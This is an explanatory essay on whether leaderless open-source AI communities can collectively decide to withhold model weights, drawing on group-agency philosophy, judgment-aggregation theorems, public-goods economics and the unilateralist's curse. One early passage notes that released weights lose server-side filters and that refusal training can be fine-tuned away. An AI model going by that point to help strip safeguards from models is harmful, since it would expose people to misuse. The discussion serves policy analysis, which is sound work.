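# Collective decision-making and agency in decentralised open-source AI communities

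## What are open-source AI communities, and what would count as a binding choice?

Open-source AI communities are made up of people and organisations that build, adapt or share AI models and tools in the open. Most members do not work for the same employer. They include volunteers, university groups, non-profits, start-ups and some very large firms. They work mainly through public websites, where anyone can download a model and post a changed version. Hugging Face, the largest site for models, had more than 18 million users and held more than 3 million models in September 2026, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). In that post, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia announced a deal to buy the site for about $12.9 billion.

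Suppose one of these groups has spent a year training a language model. The model is very good at writing software, and also at finding security holes in other people's software. Some members want to publish its weights, as the group has always done, and others want to withhold them. Nobody in the group employs anybody else, and nobody holds a position with the authority to decide. Can the group make a binding choice, and whom would it have to bind?

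### What a download hands over

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A language model turns text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Almost everything the model has learned is in the weights, which are stored as a file. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which at one byte each take up about 405 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary external hard drive. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the file so that anyone can download, run and alter it.

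Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Beyond Release* that running Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. People who can't buy this hardware can rent it, or they can use smaller models that developers train to imitate large ones. One small imitation of DeepSeek's R1 runs on a personal computer.

Anyone with the weights file and a suitable computer can run the model for any purpose, unmonitored. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose to change its behaviour, and share the original or altered version. Many safeguards can be lost or removed once the weights are released. A company that serves a model from its own computers can filter inputs and outputs, but those filters are not part of the weights. Training a model to refuse certain requests does change the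 weights, but Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a motivated user can fine-tune that behaviour away.

A developer who keeps the weights private and offers only access can tighten the filters, cut off a customer or shut the model down. Once a group publishes the weights, it can no longer do any of this. It can delete the file from the site where it first appeared, but the copies on other people's disks remain. Deletion also tends to come too late. Hugging Face (2026), in a survey of its own platform that spring, found that engagement with open models peaks almost immediately after release, so most of the copying probably happens in the period when deletion might help.

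A group that withholds a model can still release it later, provided somebody has kept the file, but it cannot undo a release. This gives cautious members a good argument for withholding that does not depend on how dangerous they think the model is. The argument is weaker than it first appears, because researchers and small firms go without the model while the group waits. In the same survey, the average period of engagement with an open model was about six weeks, so a group that publishes a year late may find that nobody wants the model any more. Members who favour release can therefore fairly answer that a long enough delay is also irreversible.

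Testing the model may not settle the dispute. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger in an AI system but "cannot show that it is safe". OpenAI faced this problem in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about the practical side of dangerous biology. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that result justified releasing the model, but a company has someone whose job is to decide, and OpenAI released it.

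### Open weights and open source

People often call any model they can download "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, wants the term used more strictly. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) ties the term to the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system without asking permission. People can run and adjust a model with only its weights, but they cannot fully inspect why it gives a particular answer, because much of the explanation lies in the training data and the code.

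The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires developers to release not only a model's weights but also the software used to prepare the data and train the model, all the training data they can legally share, and a detailed description of the rest of the data. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, Pythia, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, passed. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. The volunteers thought that BLOOM, built by a large research collaboration named BigScience, would probably pass if its makers changed the legal terms.

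Some critics find even this too lax. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in a blog post, *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, that training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that lets developers withhold some of it makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative answers that a strict rule would shut out fields such as medicine, where nobody may lawfully share the data, and that the practitioners it consulted cared more about the training code when they wanted to modify a model. Both sides have a point, but most of what is called open-source AI is open weights, which falls well short of either standard. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of the training data that the definition requires.

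The distinction matters to a group that may later want to withhold something, because the more closely a project follows the open-source ideal while it works, the less it can hold back at the end. If the data and training code are already public, an outsider with enough computing power can train a similar model without seeing the group's weights. The two models would not be identical, since even the original developers struggle to repeat a training run exactly, but the outsider's version may be good enough for their purposes.

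### The people involved, and their right to walk away

Maintainers have the right to accept or reject changes to a project's official version. Contributors write those changes, or supply data and test results, and usually have no say over what is accepted. Sponsors of computing power pay for or lend the machines used for training. Hosts store and distribute the files. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes Hugging Face as the primary host worldwide since 2019. Downstream adapters take a published model and compress it, fine-tune it or repackage it for other hardware. One person can have several of these roles, and who holds the real power differs from project to project.

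Downstream adapters, who rework models that others trained, are a substantial part of open-source AI communities. Hugging Face found that independent developers accounted for 17 per cent of downloads before 2022 and 39 per cent in 2025, with much of that share coming from individuals and small collectives who do this work. Companies also adapt existing models. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026), in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, reported from a later Hugging Face survey that most of the American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were reworkings of Chinese ones.

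Anyone who can modify a model can also fork it, which means developing an independent copy without the consent of the original maintainers. In ordinary software, the forker copies the source code, starts a project under a new name and invites others to join. With a model, the forker copies the weights and trains them further. The Open Source Initiative treats this ability as central to open source, on the grounds that everyone should be able to study and modify a system on the same footing as its first developers. People who disagree with the maintainers can therefore take a copy and leave, without having to persuade or replace them.

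Fortune (2026) reported more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's open models in six months, and Alibaba counted more than 300,000 derivatives of its Qwen family. Automated systems also fetch models, which inflates download totals. By the end of July 2026, according to 华尔街见闻, 85.6 per cent of the models on Hugging Face had been downloaded fewer than 200 times, while 1.5 per cent accounted for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. The irreversibility of a release therefore matters mainly for the few models that many people want, and a powerful new model is likely to be among them.

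### Authority, and things that resemble it

Hierarchical authority is a recognised right to command, backed by sanctions. People who receive an order must accept that the person giving it is entitled to do so, and must expect to lose something if they disobey, such as their job, salary or place in the organisation. A manager who tells an engineer to keep a model private has this kind of authority. Even in a firm, this authority is limited because sanctions can deter a leak but can't undo one. An engineer who leaks the file may lose the job, but the file remains out of the firm's control.

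Many people in open communities have power that falls short of this. A respected researcher has influence, and others may follow her advice for years, but they do nothing wrong when they stop. The only person who understands the training code has expertise, which makes people listen to him but doesn't give him a right to command them. A sponsor who owns the computers controls a resource. The sponsor can end a training run by switching the machines off, and everyone has to live with the result, but nobody has to think the sponsor was entitled to decide what the group should do.

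Maintainers are the hard case, because contributors generally recognise their right to rule on the official version, and a maintainer can refuse someone's work or shut them out of the project. This gives maintainers a kind of authority, but only over one copy of the project. Contributors can leave that authority behind by forking the project, though they usually lose some time and reach a smaller audience.

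### Three tests for a binding choice

"The community decided" can mean three things. Reaching a decision means that a recognised procedure turns many opinions into one answer that counts as the community's. Binding members means that participants who disagreed comply anyway. Binding outsiders means that the decision also limits people who took no part in it but could do what it forbids.

A project that makes a tool for fine-tuning models might have to choose between two programming languages, Python and Rust. The contributors vote under the project's voting rule and Rust wins by sixty to forty, so the community has reached a decision. Binding the members to it is not much harder. The maintainers stop accepting Python code, and the losers can learn Rust, drop out, or fork the tool and carry on in Python. The official version is in Rust whichever they choose, and the vote was only about that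 version. Millions of people outside the project go on writing Python, which makes no difference to anyone. Even a successful fork does little harm, since users then have two tools to pick from.

If the same people vote, by the same rule and margin, to withhold the weights of their powerful model, they have made a decision just as surely as before. But the maintainers' control of the official version does little to enforce it, because a dissenter with a copy of the file can upload it from a personal account in an afternoon. The group can expel her afterwards, but others will already have the model. Whether the vote binds the members therefore depends heavily on how many of them already had access to the file. If forty people have copies, all forty must comply, and the one most optimistic about releasing the model can release it alone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.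 If only the sponsor has a copy, the weights may well stay private, but because the sponsor controls the file, not because the losing side accepted the vote.

A vote to publish avoids these difficulties because one person can carry it out by uploading the file. After that, the decision requires nothing of the members who voted against it.

The two votes also differed in purpose. The Rust vote concerned the project's own tool, while the vote to withhold a model was meant to keep a capability from outsiders, who can get it from anyone else who has it. Another group may be training a comparable model without having voted to withhold it. Mozilla cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. If that is roughly right, a community that withholds a model near the frontier might delay the public appearance of similar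 abilities by some months, even if every member complies. A longer delay would require the cooperation of people outside the community, who aren't bound by its votes.

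## Can a community with no one in charge be an agent?

People can ask a company why it released a model and hold it to the answer next time. It is less clear that they can do this with a loose group of volunteers. "The community chose openness" might describe a choice the group made, or it might just mean that many people each made the same choice. Philosophers call a group an agent if it has beliefs and aims of its own and acts on them consistently over time (this sense of the word is unrelated to AI agents). A community's vote to withhold a model shows what the voters thought at the time. If the community is an agent, the vote also gives outsiders some reason to expect that it will keep to the decision next year, or at least explain why it changed its mind.

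Philosophers disagree about what makes a group an agent. Peter French focuses on how the group is organised, Christian List and Philip Pettit on what it can do, and Margaret Gilbert and Michael Bratman on the ties between its members.

### Organisation and behaviour

French argued in 1979 that a business corporation is a moral person because it has a "corporate internal decision structure". This consists of an organisation chart, which sets out the posts and how much power each holds, and rules for recognising a decision as the corporation's own, such as a rule that the board must approve any merger by a majority and in line with company policy. When the directors follow these rules, each votes for his or her own reasons, and together their votes count as the corporation's approval of the merger. The corporation's reason may be one that no director personally cares about.

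French contrasted organisations like this with mere aggregates, such as the people waiting at a bus stop. An aggregate becomes a different aggregate when its members change, whereas a corporation can replace its whole staff and carry on. His account relies more on hierarchy than the other three, because its organisational chart has levels. It may not need hierarchy, though, since it is mostly the recognition rules that turn individual acts into a group's act, and "a change passes when two thirds of the maintainers approve it" is a recognition rule that ranks nobody above anybody else. If rules that simple count, it is hard to say which groups are mere aggregates, since people who meet at the same bus stop for years develop customs too.

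Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), argue that companies, churches and states can be real agents, over and above the people who make them up. They say an agent needs representations of how things are, motivations about how things should be, and the capacity to process both and act on them. Pettit illustrates this with a small robot that keeps bottles upright. To count as an agent, the robot must be able to detect a fallen bottle, whatever its size, shape and position, and adjust its movements to stand the bottle up. By the same standard, a project that aims to publish only safe models must register the problems testers find and change what it does in response.

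A group can be an agent with nobody in charge. List's *Group agency and social ontology* describes group agency as having "individualistic" foundations, so its account doesn't require an extra mind beyond those of the members. It does require the group's judgments to fit together well enough to act on. A group that judges a model to be dangerous, judges that dangerous models should stay private, and plans to publish this one tomorrow cannot act on all three. This requirement probably also stops the account from counting too many things as agents. A market, for example, responds to shortages, but it has no set of judgments as a whole, and few people would call it an agent.

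### Ties between the members

As Gilbert points out, "we want to win" isn't always short for "each of us wants to win". She explains this by joint commitment, which people make together and none of them can cancel alone. Two people who set out on a walk together have each shown that they are ready to do so, and each knows this about the other. If one of them turns down a side road without a word, the other can fairly complain. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) identifies four features of such cases, all of which she explains by joint commitment. The parties have obligations to each other, nobody may leave early without the others' agreement, the collective goal is enough to motivate them, and each may have personal goals that conflict with it.

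Suppose five maintainers jointly commit to keeping a model's weights private, and one of them privately thinks this is a mistake. On Gilbert's account, she is still bound by the commitment, even if no one in the group has authority over anyone else. If she releases the weights, she wrongs the other four, and they have the standing to rebuke her.

Gilbert applies the same idea to belief, arguing that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it "as a body". *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* (2015) raises the worry that this may not be real belief, because a commitment to do something as a body sounds more like an agreed policy. The worry has some force for open projects. Five maintainers who have jointly committed to the view that their model is safe might keep repeating it after a bad test result, because each needs the others' agreement to stop.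 Such a group would meet Gilbert's condition for belief but do badly by List and Pettit's standard, because its position would no longer respond to evidence.

Bratman explains shared activity in terms of individual intentions. Two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it together, each intends this partly because of the other's intention, their detailed plans fit together, and all this is common knowledge between them. If one is set on red walls and the other on blue, their plans don't fit, and they will have to bargain. Bratman deliberately focused on small groups in which nobody has authority over anyone else, so his account doesn't depend on hierarchy, though it does require people to know a good deal about one another's plans, which gets harder as a group grows.

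In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Gilbert argues that people can share an intention even if some of them lack a matching intention of their own, that nobody can drop it without the others' agreement, and that each owes it to the others to play a part. She thinks accounts like Bratman's leave this out. On Bratman's account, a person who changes her mind has done nothing wrong unless something else, such as a promise, bound her. Much volunteer work on software looks more like what Bratman describes, since contributors often leave projects and the people who remain rarely feel wronged. A pact to keep a file secret is different, because each member has given up the chance to publish on the understanding that the others would too. If one member uploads it anyway, the rest will probably feel betrayed, as Gilbert would predict.

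People can share an intention to do a single job without going on to hold views as a group about anything else. Pettit thinks they become a group agent when they go further and undertake to reason as a group. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds this puzzling, because it seems only an agent could undertake that, and the group isn't one yet. A natural reply is that individuals can start the group's reasoning, with one person writing down some rules and others agreeing to follow them. But then a community that looks leaderless may owe its ability to decide to a founder who once made nearly all the decisions. In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit also allow that a group agent can sometimes arise without a joint intention, so perhaps a project can grow into one by habit.

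### A vote that contradicts itself

Even if members are willing to reason together, it is hard to combine their separate judgments into one coherent set. Suppose three maintainers, A, B and C, are deciding whether to publish a model. They agree in advance to withhold it if and only if (a) the model helps attackers more than existing tools do and (b) withholding it would delay misuse. They then vote on (a), on (b) and on whether to withhold the model.

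| | (a) Helps attackers more? | (b) Withholding delays misuse? | Withhold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Two of the three members accept (a) and two accept (b), so by its own agreed test the group should withhold the model. But two of the three also vote against withholding it. Nobody has reasoned badly, but different people make up each majority, and only A accepts both (a) and (b). Majority votes on connected questions can therefore produce contradictory group judgments, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma.

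Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. A court may have to decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable. The judges' votes on these three questions can fall into the pattern above. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) also gives a more striking case. Workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They should buy it if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers doubts a different one of these conditions, so a majority accepts each condition, but all three vote against buying the guard.

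It is difficult for a project that has to explain itself to avoid this problem by never voting on reasons, and the reasons may come up at different times anyway. The maintainers might vote in January to warn users that the model helps attackers more than existing tools do, and in June to adopt a policy paper on the grounds that withholding such models gains time. If someone proposes in September that they publish the weights, the group must either follow the earlier votes or reverse one of them. List and Pettit make the same point about a political party that promises lower taxes, then higher defence spending, and later has to vote on whether to cut spending elsewhere.

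### Why a better voting rule does not remove the problem

Majority voting isn't the only culprit. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that a whole class of procedures can fail in the same way. A procedure, for this purpose, is anything that takes each member's yes-or-no judgments and returns a set of judgments for the group. They ask it to meet three conditions:

- It should work whatever the members think, as long as each member's own judgments are complete and hang together logically (universal domain).
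- It should give no member's judgments special weight, so that the result would be the same if two members swapped opinions (anonymity).
- It should treat all questions alike, so that the group's answer to a question depends only on how members answered that question, and the same pattern of answers always gives the same result (systematicity).

They also require the group's judgments to be complete, consistent and deductively closed. That is, the group takes a side on every question, never accepts both a statement and its denial, and accepts whatever follows from what it has already accepted. By the theorem, no procedure can meet all their conditions for a group of two or more people if the questions include two separate statements, such as (a) and (b), the combined statement "both (a) and (b)", and the denial of the combined statement.

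The three maintainers' views illustrate the proof. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that the group's judgment on a statement can depend only on how many people accept it. Two people accept (a), two accept (b), and two accept "not both (a) and (b)", so the procedure must accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the group must still take a side on "not both", so it has to accept "both (a) and (b)". That implies (a), which the group has rejected, so it contradicts itself again.

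The same problem arises in larger groups. Any larger group with an odd number of people can be built from A, B and C by adding members in pairs, one who accepts both (a) and (b) and one who accepts neither. Each pair adds one vote to each of the three statements, so their totals stay equal and the same argument applies. In a group with an even number of people, equal numbers may accept "both" and "not both". The procedure must then accept the two statements together or accept neither, but it needs to accept exactly one.

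List and Pettit (2004) compared this result with the Condorcet paradox and Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which are about ranking options such as candidates in an election. Their own theorem is about logically connected questions, and it isn't simply Arrow's theorem in another form.

The theorem shows that no procedure of this kind can guarantee consistent judgments, but it doesn't imply that most votes end in contradiction. Systematicity is the easiest of the three conditions to give up, and List and Pettit admit that it is the more controversial one. Whether the model helps attackers is a question of fact, and whether to withhold it is a decision, so a group could sensibly use a different procedure for each. But a group that does this will sometimes have to overrule a majority of its own members. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out group agents, but it gives one reason to think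 that a group's judgments can't always be determined by counting its members' opinions.

### The ways out and what they cost

The three maintainers could vote only on (a) and (b) and let the answers decide the rest. They would then withhold the model, for reasons that each have majority support. This needs no boss, but it overrules B and C, who both wanted to publish. It also requires everyone to agree on which questions come first. A member who is certain that the project should publish everything may instead infer that (a) or (b) must be false. Members can vote strategically too. If B votes no on (a), against his real opinion, then (a) fails by two votes to one and the project publishes the model.

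Voting only on whether to withhold the model gives the opposite result. B and C get what they want, but for incompatible reasons, since B thinks withholding would be pointless and C thinks it unnecessary. That may do no harm until the next model arrives. Suppose that model is stronger, C now accepts (a) as well, and the group votes two to one to withhold it. People will ask why the project published the first model and not the second. The maintainers can't honestly answer that the group thought the first model wouldn't help attackers, because two of the three thought it would.

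A group can also vote on the questions in a fixed order and treat each answer as settled, so that later votes can't contradict earlier ones. If the maintainers start with (a) and (b), they withhold the model. If they vote first on release and then on (a), they publish the model, accept that it helps attackers, and must deny that withholding it would delay misuse, although two of them believe it would. If they vote first on release and then on (b), they publish the model and must deny (a). Each set of judgments is consistent, but whoever sets the order determines which one the group reaches. In a project with no formal leader, that may be the person who opened the discussion.

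Delegation is a simpler option, in which the group adopts one person's judgments as its own and is coherent if that person is. The group withholds the model if the delegate is A and publishes it if the delegate is B or C. But it gives up anonymity and can no longer claim that no one is in charge. List and Pettit describe a milder arrangement, in which the delegate steps in only when the members' votes conflict, and the members can appeal the delegate's decisions. They think company directors often have a role like this. A volunteer project could choose a delegate in the same way without giving anyone general command over the others, though the delegate would have the final say on the hardest decisions.

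Another option is to require a larger majority. List and Pettit report that a group voting on k propositions avoids outright contradictions if it accepts only what more than (k−1)/k of its members support. The maintainers have three propositions, (a), (b) and "both", so each would need more than two thirds. This works because a consistent person can accept at most two of (a), (b) and "not both", so the three can't all have the support of more than two thirds of the members. A group of thirty would need twenty-one votes, but a group of three would need unanimity, and there is no proposition on which A, B and C all agree. They would have no group view about whether the model is dangerous or whether to publish it. That would be tolerable for many questions, but with model weights, the outcome would depend on who has the file and what they do while the group has no view.

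The dilemma also disappears when members can be ordered by their opinions. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that majority voting gives consistent results if the number of members is odd and they can stand in a row so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The majority view on every question is then the view of the person in the middle, who is consistent. A, B and C can't form such a row. They could if C accepted neither (a) nor (b), because they would then run from most to least worried, and the group would agree with B. Discussion may bring people closer to such an order, but it isn't guaranteed to.

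Open-source communities can make opinions line up more quickly if some members leave. If B and C fork the project, A can carry on alone with consistent judgments, and so can they, at least about what to do. But B and C take a copy of the weights and publish it, so the fork solves the logical problem but ends any chance that the model would stay private.

### A foundation, a chat server and everyone else

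The four accounts give different answers for different kinds of community. An incorporated foundation does well on most of them. One with seven directors, written bylaws and a paid executive who carries out the board's votes has all of French's decision structure in writing. List and Pettit's account also depends on what the foundation does, and a foundation whose board hasn't met for two years can't respond to much, however good its bylaws. The directors have openly accepted their roles to one another, which is enough for a joint commitment. Seven people can also keep their plans compatible, as Bratman requires, although he didn't design his account for an executive who takes orders.

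However, the foundation is separate from the community around it. Several hundred people may have contributed code or data to the model without joining the board or agreeing to follow its decisions. When the foundation withholds the model, it acts as an agent, but those contributors aren't part of that agent.

Suppose six regulars on a chat server with 4,000 registered accounts do nearly all the work of fine-tuning a model, with no charter and no officers. French's account fits them poorly, unless they have a custom that serves as a recognition rule, such as treating a pinned message as settled once nobody has objected for a week. Bratman's fits very well, because each of the six intends that they produce the model together, they adjust their plans to one another every day, and they can all see this in the chat. They may also be jointly committed in Gilbert's sense, if each has openly signalled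 a readiness to be.

On List and Pettit's account, the six regulars are probably an agent if, when they disagree, they remember their past decisions and change course when they have reason to, but not if whoever stays online longest settles each argument by uploading a file. Pettit also includes among the elements of group agency that members acquiesce and that they authorise a voice to speak for the group. The regulars may acquiesce in almost everything and still have nobody who can state the group's position to outsiders. The owners of the server's other accounts, nearly 4,000 of them, have an even weaker claim to be part of an agent, since most have never posted and may have forgotten that they joined. If the six agree to keep a model private, it would be misleading to call that the decision of a 4,000-member community.

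The much larger group of everyone who shares models online has no common decision structure, so for French it is an aggregate. Its members also can't coordinate their plans, because most don't know that the others exist. Size alone doesn't rule out joint commitment for Gilbert, who applies the idea to whole political societies in *A Theory of Political Obligation*. But she requires each person to express a readiness to be committed with the others to doing some particular thing as a body, and this must be common knowledge among them. Someone who uploads a model has shown a readiness to share that model, but it would be a stretch to read the upload as readiness to help decide, with millions of strangers, which models nobody should share.

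Gilbert has also suggested that the simplest kind of social group may be people who have recognised one another. Most users of a download site lack even this mutual recognition. One person can build on another's model for months without either knowing the other's name, and the original developer may never learn of it.

### Shared aims without a centre

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) take a more generous view of dispersed communities. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, they define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They think a research community can have it even if its members can't all interact directly, its decisions don't pass through a central point and it has no set hierarchy. Research communities spread over several continents, for example, still produce research. Shared ideals hold such a community together, and its members keep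 renegotiating its rules and boundaries, often without saying so.

Chin and colleagues' main example is Nicolas Bourbaki, the name under which a group of mathematicians began publishing in France in the 1930s. The group aimed to formulate modern mathematics rigorously and abstractly, and became known for its distinctive style and terminology. Chin and colleagues suggest that a shared ideal of what mathematics should be held the group together.

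Bourbaki is a good example of a group that got a great deal done without being a firm or an army, but a weaker example of a dispersed community. As Chin and colleagues acknowledge, the members met regularly and went through all the drafts together, so they could notice when one chapter contradicted another, argue about it and fix it before publication. In this respect, Bourbaki was much more like the six regulars on the chat server than all the users of a download site. The example supports the claim that a group agent can do without a hierarchy, but the meetings and joint criticism may have been essential.

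The mathematical profession as a whole would be a closer match, and Chin and colleagues discuss it too. A professor of mathematics clearly belongs to it, but it is less clear whether a retired one does, or someone who does mathematical work in another department. Mathematicians can prove theorems without settling this, but if they tried to vote on something, they would first have to decide who could vote. Open-source AI communities have the same difficulty with people who download a model, adapt it slightly and post it again.

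A more basic objection is that people can have the same aim and achieve it without forming an agent. The philosopher John Searle imagined people in a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Each of them wants to stay dry, and they end up in one place, but they haven't done anything as a group. If dancers made exactly the same movements as part of an outdoor ballet, they would be acting as a group. An observer who saw only the running couldn't tell the two cases apart.

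Much of what the open-model world achieves could be like strangers running to the same shelter when it rains, each for their own reasons. Start-ups publish weights to attract customers, researchers publish them so that others can check their results, and hobbyists publish them because they enjoy it. The supply of open models grows, and many of these people are pleased that it does. They might even call this growth their common goal. But it would have happened even if each of them had thought only about their own project, so it is poor evidence that anyone set a goal for the group.

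One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the group could change its goal. Chin and colleagues require an entity in control to be able to set and reset its goals, and to have a working loop in which it senses what is going on, decides what to do and intervenes. People who share models online are quite good at sensing, since somebody usually spots a dangerous or broken model and posts about it, but each reader then decides separately what to do. If most of them came to think that a particular model should stay private, they would have no way of changing the common aim from "publish" to "publish everything except this". The foundation could make that change at its next board meeting, and the six regulars could probably make it in an evening. Chin and colleagues list being unable to come together to choose goals as one way a group can lose control.

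## Why is it harder to withhold a model together than to release it?

Suppose the six regulars on the chat server agree to keep their new model private. Any one of them could have carried out a decision to publish it, but keeping it private requires all six to stick to the agreement indefinitely.

Economic theory about when groups manage to supply something their members want partly explains why it is harder for a group to withhold a model than to release it. But it also suggests that withholding should sometimes be easier.

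### Adding up, best shot and weakest link

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people with a shared interest won't necessarily act on it. Some goods, such as clean air, benefit everyone in a group, including those who didn't help provide them. In a large group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference, so a self-interested member does better by leaving the work to others (the free-rider problem). Olson concluded that large groups won't provide themselves with such goods unless someone forces members to contribute or rewards them individually for doing so. Small groups have a better chance, especially if one member gains enough from the good to pay for all of it alone.

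Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions don't always add up, although the standard theory assumed they do. If person *i* contributes *xᵢ*, the group may get the sum of all the *xᵢ*, only the largest (best shot), or only the smallest (weakest link). The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates this with a city under attack. If the city's safety depends on the total strength of one wall, every builder's work counts. If attackers can climb over the wall at its lowest point, only the lowest stretch matters. If the city has several walls, only the highest may matter.

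Publishing a model is a best-shot good, because one person's upload makes the file available to everyone who wants it, and a second upload of the same file adds almost nothing. Restraint is a weakest-link good. If one of the forty people with copies publishes the file, outsiders have the same access as if all forty had published it. The same is true if one person carelessly leaves the file on an open server, even if everyone else has encrypted their copies.

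Most kinds of collective restraint still largely work when one person doesn't take part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes Vilfredo Pareto, who observed in 1916 that when everyone but one person refrains from something harmful, the community loses very little. For example, a river with one small polluter is still nearly clean. But withholding a model is like keeping a secret, which fails completely once one person publishes it.

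### Why free riding isn't the main problem

Hirshleifer found that free riding leaves weakest-link goods less far short of what the group needs than goods whose supply is the sum of the contributions. Best-shot goods fall furthest short. Members can't leave a weakest-link good to others, because anyone who does less reduces what he gets himself. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory in experiments where people contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it.

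David Hume noticed something similar in the eighteenth century. He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. Hume thought a thousand people could never manage it, because each would try to leave the burden to the rest. But if a thousand people have copies of a secret file, each is in the same position as one of the two neighbours, because each knows that a leak by any one of them would end the secrecy.

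This theory implies that releasing a model is harder than withholding it, which is probably true of the work before a release. Someone has to pay to train the model, and everyone else would rather wait for them to do it. But once the model exists, publishing it takes an afternoon and may bring the publisher credit or customers. Free riding therefore reduces the number of models people train, but does little to stop them from publishing the ones they have.

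The favourable result for weakest-link goods also depends on the members wanting much the same thing. In Varian's model, people weigh the benefit of a good against the cost of their own effort. If they are all alike, they supply the amount that is best for the group, whatever its size. If they differ, the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone. A larger group is more likely to include someone with a very low ratio, so the supply falls as the group grows.

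Forty people could keep a model private if they all thought it was dangerous and lost little by keeping quiet. But if one of them thinks the danger is imaginary, or has a start-up that badly needs publicity, the model is unlikely to stay private. This person isn't a free rider, because he doesn't want the model withheld.

Olson observed that firms restricting their output to keep prices high usually need every firm in the market to join, since one outsider can expand and take the gains. Each firm can therefore demand a large share of the profits in return for joining. Each person with a copy of a model's weights could likewise ask for something in return for not releasing them, such as control of the group's next project.

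### The most optimistic person decides

A group can fail to withhold a model even if nobody in it is selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone and disagree only about what that is. Each of *N* people can take some action alone, such as releasing a model. Nobody knows the action's true value to the world, *V*. Each person's estimate equals *V* plus a random error, and each person acts if their own estimate is positive.

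Suppose that releasing a model would do moderate harm, so that *V* is −1, and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Someone will release the model by mistake only if they overestimate its value by more than 1, which happens with a probability *p* of about 0.16. All *N* people hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so at least one releases the model with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This is about 0.58 for five people and 0.97 for twenty.

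The same assumptions give the chance of release under other rules, and for a model whose benefit would equal the first model's harm.

| Who can release the model | Harmful model (*V* = −1) | Beneficial model (*V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Any one of five | 0.58 | over 0.99 |
| Any one of twenty | 0.97 | over 0.99 |
| A majority of five, if all obey | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Five people, only if all agree | under 0.01 | 0.42 |

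Each person in this model is as likely to underestimate the value of a release as to overestimate it, but the person with the highest estimate decides for everyone. The more people there are, the further that estimate is likely to be above the truth. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often paid too much. If the same five people vote and keep to the result, the outcome depends on the middle estimate, which is much more reliable.

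The curse is easy to miss because a group in which anyone can publish releases nearly all of its good models, more than it would by majority vote. A community whose past models were mostly harmless may reasonably conclude that its habits work, but those habits will not prevent the release of a harmful model when it trains one.

The problem gets worse over time because people can change their minds. Bostrom and colleagues mention the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that a uranium bomb might be possible and at first resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared Germany was working on a bomb. If five people each consider a release four times, with an independent error in judgement each time, they are as likely to release the model as twenty people who each consider it once.

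### What the numbers assume

The formula treats the errors as independent, but people in the same project read the same test results and talk to one another. If all five make exactly the same error, the chance that at least one releases the harmful model falls from 0.58 to 0.16, the same as for one person. However, a vote no longer helps, because all five vote the same way. If half the variance of each error comes from a shared source, such as a flawed safety test, the chance that at least one releases the model is about 0.41, and the chance that a majority votes for release rises from 0.03 to about 0.11. Talking to each other may therefore reduce the curse but make the group's votes less reliable.

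The formula also assumes that everyone has equal power. In a real project, *N* counts only the people who can access the file, so a project with 300 contributors and one key-holder has an *N* of 1, unless someone else can build the same model. Bostrom and colleagues describe how four governments are thought to have kept the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb secret until the late 1970s, when staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked it out without having been told the secret and published it. If outsiders can train a similar model, they count towards *N* too, although the group can't invite them to a vote.

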